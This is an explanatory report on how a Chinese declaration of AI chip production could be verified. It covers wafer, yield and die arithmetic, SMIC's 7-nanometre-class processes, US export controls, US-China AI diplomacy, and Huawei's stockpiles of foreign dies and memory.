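# Verifying production declarations from China's state-backed chipmakers

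## What a chip production declaration would contain and who in China would make it

A chip production declaration is a state's formal statement of where it makes advanced computer chips, on which production lines and in what quantity. No state had issued one for AI chips by December 2026. The idea comes from proposals for international AI agreements under which governments would limit or track computing power by recording the specialised processors that AI developers need. China is the difficult case because it makes these processors at home, in largely state-backed companies that the United States has spent seven years trying to hold back.

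Suppose China declared that in one year its factories had started 120,000 advanced wafers, completed 8 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory and finished 900,000 AI processors. (These figures, and those based on them below, are invented.) Officials in Washington would have to decide whether to believe the declaration, since the numbers for the named factories might be false, or China might have left a factory out.

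Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend tracking chips through their supply chain over searching for secret data centres, because few companies make the chips and a hidden data centre may be hard to find. Developers can also increasingly spread one training run across many sites. A verifier would first establish where the chips are, either from self-reports backed by inspections or by monitoring the factories, and would then monitor the chips themselves. Scher and Thiergart assume that the likely cheat is a well-resourced state, so a self-report is only a starting point.

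*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a fuller scheme, in which a coalition led by the United States and China would locate existing AI chips, track new production and monitor use. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for it does not exist and that verification could leak sensitive information. Their draft gives a sense of how exact the declared numbers would need to be, which depends on how a chip is made.

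### From wafer to finished processor

Production begins with a wafer, a thin disc of silicon, 300 millimetres across in advanced plants. Machines build circuits on it in layers. For each layer, a lithography machine uses light to project a pattern onto the wafer, and other machines etch the pattern or deposit material. The finest patterns call for extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography. China cannot buy EUV machines, though it can buy some of the older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, so its most advanced factory lines print one layer in several steps, a technique called multipatterning. The resulting chips belong to the "7-nanometre class", a label that refers to how densely the transistors are packed and doesn't mean that any part of the chip has to measure seven nanometres.

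The basic figure is wafer starts per month, the number of wafers that enter a production line each month. The wafers a plant starts in a year differ from those it finishes, because an advanced wafer can spend three months or more in the factory and some are scrapped during production. Many of the wafers started in November, for example, leave the plant the following year. A useful declaration would therefore give both wafers started and wafers finished, by plant, process and product. The breakdown by product is necessary because a line that makes AI processors can also make phone processors.

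Each finished wafer carries many copies of the same circuit. The factory tests them and then cuts the wafer into dies, single pieces of silicon. A standard approximation gives the number of whole dies of area $A$ that fit on a wafer of diameter $d$:

$$N \approx \frac{\pi d^2}{4A} - \frac{\pi d}{\sqrt{2A}}$$

The first term divides the wafer's area by the die's, and the second subtracts the partial dies at the edge. For a large AI die of 600 square millimetres, this gives about 118 minus 27, or roughly 90 dies per wafer. The yield is the share of dies that work, so at a yield of 40% the wafer supplies 36 good dies.

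Memory comes from a separate factory. An AI processor needs data faster than ordinary memory can deliver it, so designers place high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside the processor. The memory maker produces thin dies of DRAM, the standard working memory of computers, runs vertical connections through them and stacks them, often eight or twelve high. The state could declare how many memory wafers went into HBM and how many working stacks were made, by HBM generation and stack height.

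At the last stage, advanced packaging, a plant joins processor dies and HBM stacks on a shared base with very dense wiring. Suppose that each processor in the example contains two dies and eight stacks, and that a tenth of the packages fail their final test. The year's declaration might then look like this:

| Stage | Figures to declare | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Wafer fabrication | Wafers started; wafers finished | 120,000; 114,000 |
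| Die testing | Dies tested; dies that work | 10.26 million; 4.1 million |
| Memory stacking | Working HBM stacks | 8 million |
| Packaging | Packages assembled; packages that work | 1 million; 900,000 |
| Year-end stock | Unused dies; unused stacks | 2.1 million; none |

The last row, good dies in storage, is easy to forget. Memory is the bottleneck in this example. Eight million stacks are enough for only a million processors, so 2.1 million good dies are left over at the end of the year. A government that declared only its 900,000 finished processors would be telling the truth, but it would also have the dies for another million, which it could assemble as soon as it found the memory. A single total is therefore a poor declaration. Figures for every stage would show the stored dies, and they are also harder to invent because each one limits the next.

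### Capacity and output

A line's capacity is the number of wafers it could process, while its output is what it finished in working order. The wafer line in the example started 10,000 wafers a month, but it might have machines for 20,000. A declaration of "20,000 wafers a month" would then be correct for capacity but double the real number of starts. Companies and analysts often quote wafers per month without specifying whether they mean installed capacity or wafers being processed, so a treaty would need to define which figure must be declared.

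The parties to an agreement would want figures for both output and capacity. Output shows how many chips have been made, and spare capacity shows how fast that number could rise if a government withdrew. Capacity depends on what the equipment is making. Multipatterning sends each wafer through the lithography machines more often, so the same equipment can process fewer 7-nanometre-class wafers than simpler ones. A capacity figure is therefore meaningful only alongside the process and product mix it assumes.

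### Correctness and completeness

Nuclear inspectors distinguish between a declaration's correctness and its completeness. A declaration is correct if its figures are true for the plants the state has declared, and complete if the state has declared every plant and line it should.

Suppose China declares two plants, A and B, which each start 5,000 wafers a month, or 120,000 a year in total. Inspectors visit both, check the records, count wafers and find that the figures are accurate. But the declaration omits plant C, which starts 2,500 wafers a month. Actual production is therefore 150,000 wafers a year, and a fifth of it is missing from the declaration, even though everything declared is correct. Plant C could even be a second line on another floor of plant A, where its engineers and deliveries would not look unusual.

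China could also name all three plants but distort the figures for one of them. Inspectors could catch this more easily than an omitted plant, because they would know which plant to check. To confirm that no plant has been left out, they need evidence from places nobody has pointed out to them, and they can never fully complete that task.

How large an error matters depends on the agreement. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, no one could keep more computing power outside monitored facilities than that of 16 Nvidia H100 AI chips. One wafer in the example yields enough dies for 18 processors, so if each roughly matched an H100, a single stray wafer would break the limit, provided its holder also had the memory. Scher and colleagues also note that frontier AI development takes thousands of chips. A verifier concerned only with that scale could overlook one stray wafer, but not a thousand.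 Plant C would start that many wafers in 12 days, enough for about 18,000 processors.

Small errors at declared plants also add up. The example has 10.26 million tested dies. If the true yield were 41% and the declared yield 40%, about 100,000 working dies, enough for 50,000 processors, would go undeclared even without a hidden factory.

### The producers

The Chinese government would sign the declaration, and the companies would have to supply the figures. The main ones are:

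- SMIC (Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation) in Shanghai, the country's largest foundry, which is a company that makes chips to other firms' designs. It makes 7-nanometre-class processors for Huawei, the telecoms and electronics group that also designs the Ascend line of AI chips.
- Huali, a smaller Shanghai foundry in the Hua Hong group. Its established lines make much less dense chips, of the 28-nanometre class, but it is an obvious candidate for a second domestic source of advanced processors.
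- A cluster of newer factories that US officials and industry analysts link to Huawei, among them Pengxinwei, Pengxinxu and the memory maker SwaySure, all in Shenzhen. Outsiders know less about these plants than about any others on the list.
- CXMT (ChangXin Memory Technologies) in Hefei, China's leading DRAM maker and its main hope for home-made HBM.
- Packaging companies such as JCET, Tongfu Microelectronics and SJ Semiconductor, which assemble and test chips for many customers.

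Several well-known Chinese AI chip companies are absent because they own no wafer factory. Biren, Iluvatar CoreX, Moore Threads and MetaX design chips and pay others to make them, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Chipmakers Turn to Domestic Suppliers Amid Tighter US Export Controls* (2026). Until the latest US rules, several Chinese designers were still using the foundry supply chains of South Korea's Samsung and Taiwan's TSMC, according to Caixin's *美国新规收紧中国芯片企业海外代工渠道 影响何如？* (2026). A production declaration covers only chips made in China, so its total would differ from a count of Chinese-designed AI chips.

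### US controls since 2019

Export controls explain both why these companies matter and why they might be reluctant to open their books. The main steps were these:

- May 2019: the US Commerce Department put Huawei on the Entity List, which names organisations to which suppliers may not send controlled goods without a licence. In 2020 it extended the restriction to chips that foreign factories make with US technology, and Huawei lost TSMC as its manufacturer.
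- December 2020: the department added SMIC, with a presumption that it would refuse licences for equipment uniquely necessary for chips at 10 nanometres and below.
- October 2022: the controls widened from named companies to the whole country. They covered powerful AI chips, and also the tools and US expertise that go into Chinese plants making advanced logic or memory. A revision in October 2023 closed gaps in the chip limits.
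- December 2024: the department added 140 organisations to the Entity List, including SwaySure and Pengxinxu, and controlled HBM itself for the first time. CXMT was not among the additions.
- January 2025: a "foundry due diligence" rule told chip factories outside China to presume that an advanced logic chip is a controlled AI chip unless they can show otherwise.
- September 2025: the Affiliates Rule extended the restrictions on listed companies to firms in which they hold at least half the ownership. Washington suspended it that November as part of a trade truce.
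- November 2026: a new rule tightened the terms for foundries and packaging companies that serve Chinese designers, and restricted China's remote use of US chips.

The Affiliates Rule would apply to the kind of corporate network that a declaration has to map, but it is suspended until 10 January 2027 under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026). The bureau runs export controls for the Commerce Department.

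The November 2026 rule took effect on the 19th. Its manufacturing clause matters more for production than the data centre provisions, which received most of the press coverage. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) explains that the clause leaves foundries and packaging companies fewer ways to rebut the January 2025 presumption when Washington has neither approved nor authorised the designer. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026) reports that overseas data centres serving companies from China and several other countries must now identify their end users, and that chip sales to five countries with a high risk of diversion face extra licensing.

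This will probably send more Chinese orders to Chinese factories. Biren now buys its manufacturing and packaging from domestic suppliers, Yicai Global reports, and Enflame, another designer, is developing AI chips for data centres on a domestic supply chain. These are statements from companies whose share prices had just fallen or whose customers needed reassurance, and an industry analyst quoted by Yicai Global doubted that firms could be sure when, or at what scale, they would get manufacturing capacity. If the shift happens, a Chinese declaration would cover a larger share of the country's AI chips than it would have a year earlier, and more customers would compete for the same few advanced production lines.

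### Where diplomacy stands

The two governments talked about AI repeatedly in 2026. The commitments they announced concern incidents and military use, and leave chip production out.

At their Washington summit in September, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and scheduled an AI dialogue for November, according to the Associated Press' *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The White House said the dialogue was for exchanging views on risks and benefits. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, notes that the White House did not define an incident, and quotes Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, who warned that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance" and rejected any "globalist scheme of control". The same objection would probably rule out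 foreign inspectors in chip factories, especially since a mutual arrangement would open American factories to them too.

In early November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told an audience at the National Committee on US-China Relations that the dialogue now existed and that the two sides were setting up the warning channel, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. It is unclear whether the session due in November took place.

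Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He mentioned chips only as something for the United States to withhold. The most advanced chip China could buy under licence was still Nvidia's H200, and China had ordered few of them while it tried to build its own. Bessent guessed that the Chinese were "probably many years behind", a judgement that a credible production declaration would test.

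Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, lists AI chips and export controls among the disputes the meeting left open. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami. The trade truce and the suspension of the Affiliates Rule both expire on 10 January 2027.

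## SMIC's 7-nanometre-class wafers and the problem of yield

SMIC's wafers would probably be the largest item in a Chinese declaration of processor production. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) reported that Huawei outsourced all its high-volume chips to SMIC, both the Ascend AI processors and the Kirin processors for phones. Inspectors could count the wafers that enter SMIC's lines, but they would also need the yield to calculate the number of working chips. SMIC does not publish its yield, which is probably low, largely because of how the company prints its finest layers.

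### How multipatterning works

The wavelength of light limits how fine a pattern a lithography machine can print in one exposure. Engineers measure fineness by pitch, the distance from the start of one line to the start of the next. The smallest pitch is

$$p_{\min} = \frac{2 k_1 \lambda}{NA}$$

where $\lambda$ is the wavelength, $NA$ describes how wide a cone of light the lens can gather, and $k_1$ reflects how hard the engineers push the optics (it cannot fall below 0.25). The best DUV machines use light of 193 nanometres and put a layer of water between lens and wafer, which raises $NA$ to 1.35. With a realistic $k_1$ of 0.28, the smallest pitch is 80 nanometres. EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, so an EUV machine can print much finer lines in one go.

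SMIC's newest chips have lines far closer together than 80 nanometres. Ahmad and Wagner (2026), in *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?*, imaged cross-sections of Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone processor. The silicon fins that form its transistors have a pitch of about 32 nanometres. The lowest layer of wiring has a pitch of 32.5 nanometres, and the next two have pitches of 38 and 40. The wires become coarse enough for a single DUV exposure only several layers up, where the pitch is 80 to 82 nanometres.

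To get from 80 nanometres to 40, a factory can use self-aligned double patterning:

1. The lithography machine prints a row of temporary ridges with a pitch of 80 nanometres.
2. A deposition machine coats the ridges and the gaps between them with a thin, even film.
3. An etching machine removes the film from the flat surfaces, so that it remains only on the two sides of each ridge.
4. A further etch removes the ridges. Two thin walls of film now stand where each ridge was, and the pitch is 40 nanometres.
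5. A last etch transfers the pattern of the walls into the layer below.

Quadruple patterning uses the walls from step 4 as new ridges and repeats the coating and etching, so each original ridge produces four lines. Ahmad and Wagner infer that SMIC makes its fins this way, from ridges with a pitch of 128 nanometres. The lowest wiring layer also fits quadruple patterning, while the layers at 38 and 40 nanometres fit double patterning.

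These steps produce only long parallel lines. To make a circuit, the factory has to cut the lines with more exposures, and each cut must land within a few nanometres of its target. An older form of double patterning splits the pattern between two masks and exposes them one after the other, so any misalignment between the two exposures shifts half the lines.

The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, quantified the extra work in an April 2026 report that argues for tighter export controls. A modern 7-nanometre chip goes through more than 80 lithography steps, and a plant without EUV must double or quadruple about a dozen of the most critical. The institute estimates that Chinese plants therefore spend one and a half to two times as many hours of immersion lithography on each wafer as TSMC spends with its best EUV machines. The additional deposition and etching also keep each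 wafer in the factory longer.

Each added step is another chance for a particle to land on the wafer or a line to end up the wrong width. In the lowest wiring layer of the Kirin 9030, Ahmad and Wagner found wires whose widths alternate between roughly 21.5 and 24 nanometres, and trenches that narrow towards the bottom more than in the layers above. Some of that narrowing is deliberate, because it helps copper fill the trench, but a wire that is too thin or a trench that fills badly can ruin the die.

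### N+1, N+2 and N+3

SMIC's 7-nanometre-class processes are called N+1, N+2 and N+3. N+1 reached the market in a chip for mining Bitcoin. The analysis firm TechInsights took the chip apart in July 2022 and found that SMIC had already been shipping it for a year, according to the Taiwanese trade outlet DIGITIMES. N+2 followed in 2023 in Huawei's Kirin 9000S, and Huawei used it again for the Kirin 9010 and 9020. The Kirin 9030 uses N+3.

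Ahmad and Wagner put N+3 at 113.4 million transistors per square millimetre, slightly above the 107.7 million they measured for TSMC's N6, a process of the same class. Both figures are based on the sizes of two standard circuit blocks, a simple logic gate (weighted 60%) and a storage element (40%). The figures show how tightly each process can pack transistors, but the average density of a finished chip is lower.

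The teardown gives dimensions for N+2 but no density. The basic cell shrank by 9.5% in each direction between N+2 and N+3, which implies about 93 million transistors per square millimetre for N+2 if the layout inside the cell stayed the same. The teardown has no comparable measurement for N+1.

A treaty that defines wafers by process name would leave room for dispute over which wafers it covers. Ahmad and Wagner call N+3 SMIC's third-generation 7-nanometre process. Nikkei Asia's *China aims for fivefold increase in advanced chip output* describes it as an enhanced 7-nanometre process meant to perform like a 5-nanometre one, and reports that Huawei's latest Ascend chips use it too. If an agreement covered "7-nanometre wafers", China could leave out N+3 on the grounds that it belongs to the next class. A threshold in transistors per square millimetre would avoid that argument, since a laboratory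 can measure density on any chip it buys.

### Estimates of advanced wafer capacity

The public estimates of how many such wafers China makes are far apart.

| Source and date | What the figure covers | Wafers a month |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues, September 2025 | SMIC alone; capacity at 7 nanometres and below | 45,000 by the end of 2025; 60,000 in 2026; 80,000 in 2027 |
| Nikkei Asia, February 2026, current level | All of China; output at the 7- or even 5-nanometre level | Under 20,000 |
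| Nikkei Asia, February 2026, target | The same | 100,000 within one to two years |

The date of the Nikkei figures comes from TrendForce's contemporary summary, *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026). Nikkei's article gives numbers of wafers without stating a period, so the table lists them as monthly, following industry practice. One of Nikkei's sources also mentioned a plan to add 500,000 wafers of capacity by 2030.

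Neither estimate is for 7 nanometres only. Patel and colleagues forecast what SMIC's lines could process, while Nikkei's two sources described what the whole country was producing, so idle machinery could explain part of the gap. Even so, it is odd that the national figure is less than half the figure for one company, especially as Patel and colleagues call their estimate conservative.

The national total will also become harder to estimate as more companies start making advanced chips. According to Nikkei, Hua Hong has begun work on them under pressure from central and local governments, and several Huawei-linked factories in southern China are preparing to do the same. Ahmad and Wagner write that SMIC is licensing N+2 and N+3 to Hua Hong at the government's direction. A wafer made with SMIC's process could then come from another company's plant.

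Counting lithography machines gives a ceiling on output that is too high to be a useful check on a declaration. The American Enterprise Institute estimates that Chinese buyers took about 90 immersion DUV machines in 2024, each with a theoretical maximum of 2.4 million passes over a wafer in a year. If an advanced wafer needs about 100 passes, those machines alone could support some 2.2 million wafers a year, or 180,000 a month, which is nine times Nikkei's figure for actual output. But this calculation assumes that the machines never stop and that no other equipment is short, and Chinese factories also use immersion machines for much simpler chips.

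### What SMIC publishes

SMIC is listed in Hong Kong and Shanghai, so it reports results every quarter. For the third quarter of 2026 it reported revenue of $3.19 billion, capacity of 1,116,800 wafers a month and utilisation of 97.3%, according to *中芯国际三季度收入毛利率超指引，净利润环比下降10.6%* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Utilisation is the number of wafers produced divided by the estimated capacity for the quarter.

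The capacity figure is in 8-inch equivalents. SMIC's *Announcement of 2026 Interim Results* (2026) counts one standard 12-inch logic wafer as 2.25 of these, the ratio of the two wafers' areas. Capacity in the third quarter was therefore equivalent to about 496,000 12-inch wafers a month. That total is compatible with either the 60,000 advanced wafers that Patel and colleagues forecast for 2026, which would be 12% of it, or Nikkei's 20,000, which would be 4%.

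Utilisation narrows the range a little. In the third quarter, SMIC left at most 2.7% of its capacity idle, or about 13,400 12-inch wafers a month. If it had capacity for 45,000 advanced wafers a month, it would have made more than 31,000 even if all the idle capacity was on its advanced lines. That is well above Nikkei's national figure for the start of the year. In the second quarter utilisation was 93.7%, and the same arithmetic allows as few as 14,300. Both estimates could therefore have been right in the spring only if more than four-fifths of SMIC's idle capacity was on the lines its customers most wanted. More likely, one estimate is wrong or SMIC's published capacity treats its advanced lines differently. The conversion rule covers "standard logic" wafers, and wafers that need quadruple patterning are unlikely to count as standard.

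The published figures also show a gap between production and sales. Capacity multiplied by utilisation gives about 3.26 million 8-inch equivalents for the third quarter, while SMIC sold 3.03 million. The difference equals about 33,500 12-inch wafers a month, more than Nikkei's estimate for all of China's advanced output. Wafers in storage, development work and counting conventions could easily account for the gap, so it isn't evidence of hidden production. But an inspector would have to ask about it, because figures published for investors are too coarse to verify production.

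Revenue by application is no more helpful. 凤凰网 calculates from SMIC's percentages that sales of wafers for computers and tablets rose by about 60% over the year, while sales for smartphones fell by about 10%. AI processors could be in the computer and tablet category, but SMIC does not say so. In *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*, Ma (2026) reports for the state-run *Global Times* that SMIC's co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, attributed the quarter's unexpectedly high revenue to AI-related demand for power-management, specialty memory and controller chips, none of which is an AI processor.

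SMIC used to publish more about its revenue by manufacturing process. In the second quarter of 2020, according to DIGITIMES, it stopped reporting the revenue share of its FinFET processes, which build transistors on upright fins. From the first quarter of 2022 it dropped the breakdown by process altogether. Its interim report for 2026 breaks revenue down by region, application and wafer size, and lists no research project finer than 28 nanometres. An executive told Nikkei that SMIC does not explicitly describe any of its plants as "advanced".

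The first omission came before the United States added SMIC to the Entity List in December 2020, so sanctions don't seem to explain all of this. Shilov's *SMIC Removes Mentions of 14nm Node* attributes that omission to 14-nanometre sales being so small that the company merged them with its 28-nanometre sales. The later silence is harder to explain that way, since by 2022 SMIC was shipping 7-nanometre-class chips and had an obvious reason to keep quiet about them.

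### From defects to yield

Even a complete and accurate wafer count would leave the number of working dies uncertain. The simplest model of yield assumes that fatal defects fall on the wafer at random, like raindrops on paving stones, with an average of $D$ defects per square centimetre. A die of area $A$ then catches $A \times D$ defects on average, and the probability that it catches none is

$$Y = e^{-A D}$$

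This explains why a difficult process hurts AI chips more than phone chips. Patel and colleagues call SMIC's yields poor without giving a percentage. The American Enterprise Institute quotes an estimate as low as 20%, but for SMIC's 5-nanometre process. Take 20% as an assumption for a large AI die of 665 square millimetres made on a 7-nanometre-class line. Solving the formula for $D$ gives $-\ln(0.20)/6.65$, or about 0.24 defects per square centimetre. The same line would then produce the following, using the formula for dies per wafer from the previous section:

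| Die area | Whole dies per wafer | Yield | Working dies per wafer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 140 mm² (about the size of the Kirin 9030) | 449 | 71% | 320 |
| 400 mm² | 143 | 38% | 54 |
| 665 mm² | 80 | 20% | 16 |

A wafer of phone chips contains about four times as much working silicon as a wafer of the largest AI dies. Patel and colleagues say this made phone processors more attractive commercially, which is one reason SMIC devoted a fairly small share of its advanced capacity to Ascend in 2025. The government could overrule such commercial choices, and Nikkei's sources say that central and local authorities already help decide how much capacity each chip designer gets.

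Real defects tend to cluster, which spoils some dies several times over and spares others. A common correction is

$$Y = \left(1 + \frac{A D}{\alpha}\right)^{-\alpha}$$

where a smaller $\alpha$ means more clustering. With $\alpha = 2$ and the same 20% yield on the 665-square-millimetre die, the 400-square-millimetre die yields about 33% instead of 38%, and the phone-sized die 63% instead of 71%. An outsider who knows the yield of one product can therefore estimate the yield of another, but only to within several percentage points. On a large line that is tens of thousands of dies a month.

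### What a false yield could conceal

Suppose SMIC runs 20,000 wafers a month, the most that Patel and colleagues' baseline scenario assigns to Ascend, and uses them all for an AI die of 400 square millimetres, a size chosen only as an example. Each wafer holds 143 whole dies, so the line makes 2.86 million dies a month, including defective ones. A 30% yield would give 858,000 working dies a month, and a 50% yield would give 1.43 million.

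Suppose the true yield is 50% and China declares 30%. Inspectors counting wafers would find every one where the declaration says it is, but the declaration would omit about 570,000 working dies a month. At two dies per processor, that is enough for 285,000 processors, provided that Huawei could also get the memory. Making as many dies at a secret plant with the same yield would require a line of 8,000 wafers a month, with its own building, machines and staff, which would cost much more than understating the yield.

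The producer might not even have to invent the percentage. Designers often build spare cores into a large chip so that they can switch off a faulty core and still sell the chip. If 30% of the dies are flawless and another 20% work with some cores disabled, the producer could defensibly report a yield of either 30% or 50%. To remove this ambiguity, the parties would have to agree that any die fit for use in a processor counts as working.

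Yield also usually rises as engineers learn to run a process, so a state could submit last year's lower figure and blame slow paperwork. Requiring monthly yields for every product would make this excuse harder to sustain. Under the simple model, a 30% yield on the 400-square-millimetre die means 0.30 defects per square centimetre, and a 50% yield means 0.17. A phone processor of 140 square millimetres on the same line would yield 66% in the first case and 78% in the second. SMIC would therefore have to falsify the phone processor's yield too, and keep the two sets of figures consistent as both improved.

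For the number of working dies to be testable, then, a declaration needs at least four kinds of figure.

N+2 and N+3 wafers can give different numbers of working dies, so a combined total of wafer starts would conceal the effect of moving production from one process to the other. If a 665-square-millimetre design moved from N+2 to N+3 and shrank in full proportion to the increase in density, it would measure about 544 square millimetres, and a wafer would hold 101 dies instead of 80. N+3 would then give more working dies per wafer as long as its defect density stayed below about 0.34 per square centimetre, compared with the 0.24 assumed for N+2.

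Die size determines how many candidate chips each wafer holds. It is also the easiest figure to verify, since anyone with a finished chip can open it and measure the die.

A declaration should give yield by product and month and define what counts as a working die. Inspectors would need test records or samples to check the yield, because they can't work it out from the number of wafers.

**Scrap** includes both the wafers that the plant discards during production and the dies that fail their tests. A plant that wrote off 1,000 good wafers a month as damaged would gain another 71,500 working dies at a 50% yield. Rejected dies matter even more, because the plant in the example would report about 2 million rejects a month but have only 1.43 million. It would have to produce the missing 570,000 or say that it had already destroyed them. An agreement that let plants crush their rejects before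 anyone had counted them would give up the most direct physical check on yield.

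## Telling Chinese production from stockpiled foreign parts

Even an exact count of SMIC's working dies would not show how many AI processors China can build, because Huawei has also been using foreign parts. A processor assembled in China may contain Taiwanese dies and South Korean memory, yet leave the same packaging plant under the same product name as one made with dies from a Chinese wafer factory.

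A declaration therefore has to start with an opening inventory, a count of the parts and finished chips in storage on the day the agreement begins. For each kind of part, the figures then have to balance:

$$\text{opening stock} + \text{production} + \text{imports} = \text{use} + \text{losses} + \text{closing stock}$$

Without the first term, a government could explain any surplus chips as old stock.

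Figures from Cambricon, a Beijing designer whose AI chips SMIC makes, illustrate the problem. Its 2025 annual report gives 127,673 units produced and 117,436 sold, according to the research group Epoch AI. From the reported growth rates, Epoch AI calculates that Cambricon produced about 25,000 and sold about 38,900 in 2024. Over the two years, Cambricon sold about 3,700 more chips than it produced. If the production and sales figures cover the same products, it must have had at least that many in stock at the start of 2024. Epoch AI instead attributes the 2024 gap between sales and production to small chips for devices outside data centres.

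### The foreign stockpiles

Huawei lost access to TSMC in 2020 but later obtained TSMC dies through the Chinese chip designer Sophgo. Patel and colleagues at the analysis firm SemiAnalysis put the total at more than 2.9 million. Government officials told the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, that it was "more than 2 million", according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC*. The Ascend 910B processor uses one of these dies and the 910C uses two. The two estimates differ by 900,000 dies, which would be enough for 450,000 910Cs.

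heise online's *Mystery surrounding TSMC chips in Huawei accelerators* reports that Sophgo denies passing the chips on. The Korea Times (2024) quotes Huawei as saying it had produced no chips through TSMC since the 2020 rules took effect. An honest opening inventory would require Huawei to list dies it has implied it does not have.

The memory stockpile is better documented, and Huawei's suppliers had time to buy much of it legally before the US controls of December 2024 took effect. Patel and colleagues report that Samsung sold 11.4 million HBM stacks directly to China, 7 million of them in the month after the controls were announced but before they were enforced. Other suppliers and routes bring their total to 13 million, enough for 1.6 million 910Cs at eight stacks each. Epoch AI's analysis of Huawei's production refers to "more than 10 million" stacks but uses 13 million in its calculations.

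More memory arrived after the controls. Patel and colleagues allege that two distributors, CoAsia and Faraday, supplied HBM attached to chips that did not work. Buyers could then remove the memory, a practice that Notebookcheck's *TSMC die and Samsung memory confirmed in Huawei 910C* also describes. An opening inventory would have to include both loose HBM stacks and those inside such products.

### What TechInsights found in the 910C

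TechInsights found a TSMC-made die in a 910B in 2024. A year later it took apart several 910Cs and found parts from TSMC and the South Korean memory makers Samsung and SK Hynix, according to Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025). The full Bloomberg article, which a Chinese-language forum user reposted as *华为昇腾910C芯片被曝使用台积电、三星和SK海力士的先进组件*, adds that the memory was HBM2E, an older generation, and that the Samsung and SK Hynix stacks were in different samples.

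TSMC replied that the dies appeared to match the one TechInsights had analysed in October 2024, and that it had since stopped making and shipping that chip. SK Hynix said it had ended all transactions with Huawei in 2020, and Samsung said it had no business relationship with the companies named in the US rules. Even if such a statement is true, the manufacturer's parts can end up in a Huawei processor if a distributor resells them.

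The teardown shows that Huawei put foreign parts into at least some 910Cs, but not how many. Patel and colleagues count dies from both TSMC and SMIC in Huawei's shipments.

### The dispute over 2025 output

In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the US official in charge of export controls, told a House subcommittee that Huawei's Ascend "production capacity for 2025 will be at or below 200,000", according to *Huawei's Advanced AI Chip Capacity Assessed at Only 200,000/Year*. In September, Patel and colleagues forecast shipments of 805,000. The table also shows an estimate from the brokerage Bernstein, cited by Epoch AI, and Huawei's plans as Bloomberg reported them that month, in an article Gulf News republished as *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*.

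| Source | 910B units | 910C units | All units | Dies in those units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department | Not given | Not given | 200,000 or fewer | At most 400,000 |
| Gulf News | Not given | About 300,000 | Up to 700,000, if the rest are 910Bs | Up to 1 million |
| Bernstein | 350,000 | 350,000 | 700,000 | 1.05 million |
| Patel and colleagues | 152,000 | 653,000 | 805,000 | 1.46 million |
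| Epoch AI | About 200,000 | About 600,000 | 800,000 | 1.4 million |

Epoch AI compares other analysts' estimates and gives the most weight to that of Patel and colleagues, so its row is not an independent check. Mizuho Securities estimated 700,000 units in May 2025, assuming a yield of about 30% for the 910C, according to TechNode's *Huawei to ship 700,000 Ascend AI chips in 2025 despite yield challenges* (2025). The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calls 800,000 a "very aggressive" assumption and double the highest public estimate. But it was written after Huawei published its roadmap in September 2025, and Mizuho's figure had been public for months by then.

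Part of the gap could come from comparing capacity with shipments, since a company can ship more than it can make by drawing on stock. Huawei's 805,000 units in 2025 contain 1.46 million dies, and its roughly 500,000 units in 2024 contain another 550,000. If a fifth of the packages failed, Huawei would have needed about 2.5 million dies over the two years. Its stockpile of 2.9 million TSMC dies would have covered that without any from SMIC. Huawei could therefore have shipped 805,000 processors in 2025 even if Kessler was right about what China could make.

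Epoch AI similarly suggests that the Commerce figure may cover only chips from a wholly Chinese supply chain. Taken literally, this doesn't work, because a wholly Chinese 910C needs Chinese HBM, and CXMT had shipped so little by September 2025 that the total should have been close to zero.

The department may have counted all processors with Chinese dies, wherever their memory was made. If so, it disagrees with Patel and colleagues, who expected SMIC to make enough dies in 2025 for 1 million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs. That is nearly 2.5 million dies, compared with at most 400,000 for the Commerce figure. With 80 whole dies on a wafer and Mizuho's 30% yield, SMIC would have needed about 8,700 wafers a month to match Patel and colleagues' forecast and 1,400 to match the Commerce figure.

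Different definitions can thus explain the gap in finished processors, but they still leave a sixfold disagreement about how many dies were made in China. Timing may account for some of that, because Kessler spoke in June and Bloomberg's sources said Huawei's output improved over the summer. Kessler was also defending the export controls to Congress. The rest looks like a real dispute about how many wafers SMIC allocated to Ascend chips and how many of the dies worked.

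The forecast by Patel and colleagues also implies a stock of unused dies. They estimate that China could have finished 1.175 million Ascends in 2025 if memory had not run short. By their figures, dies for 370,000 processors would have been left over at the end of the year for lack of memory, and would belong in the opening inventory for 2026.

### Epoch AI's balance sheet for 2026

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million Ascend processors in 2026. It divides them by the memory they use:

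| Processor | Units | Source of the memory |
|---|---|---|
| 950PR | 750,000 | Ordinary low-power DRAM, probably from CXMT |
| 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM stockpile, stretched by smuggling in 2025 |
| 950DT | 240,000 | HBM from CXMT and the smaller Chinese maker XMC |
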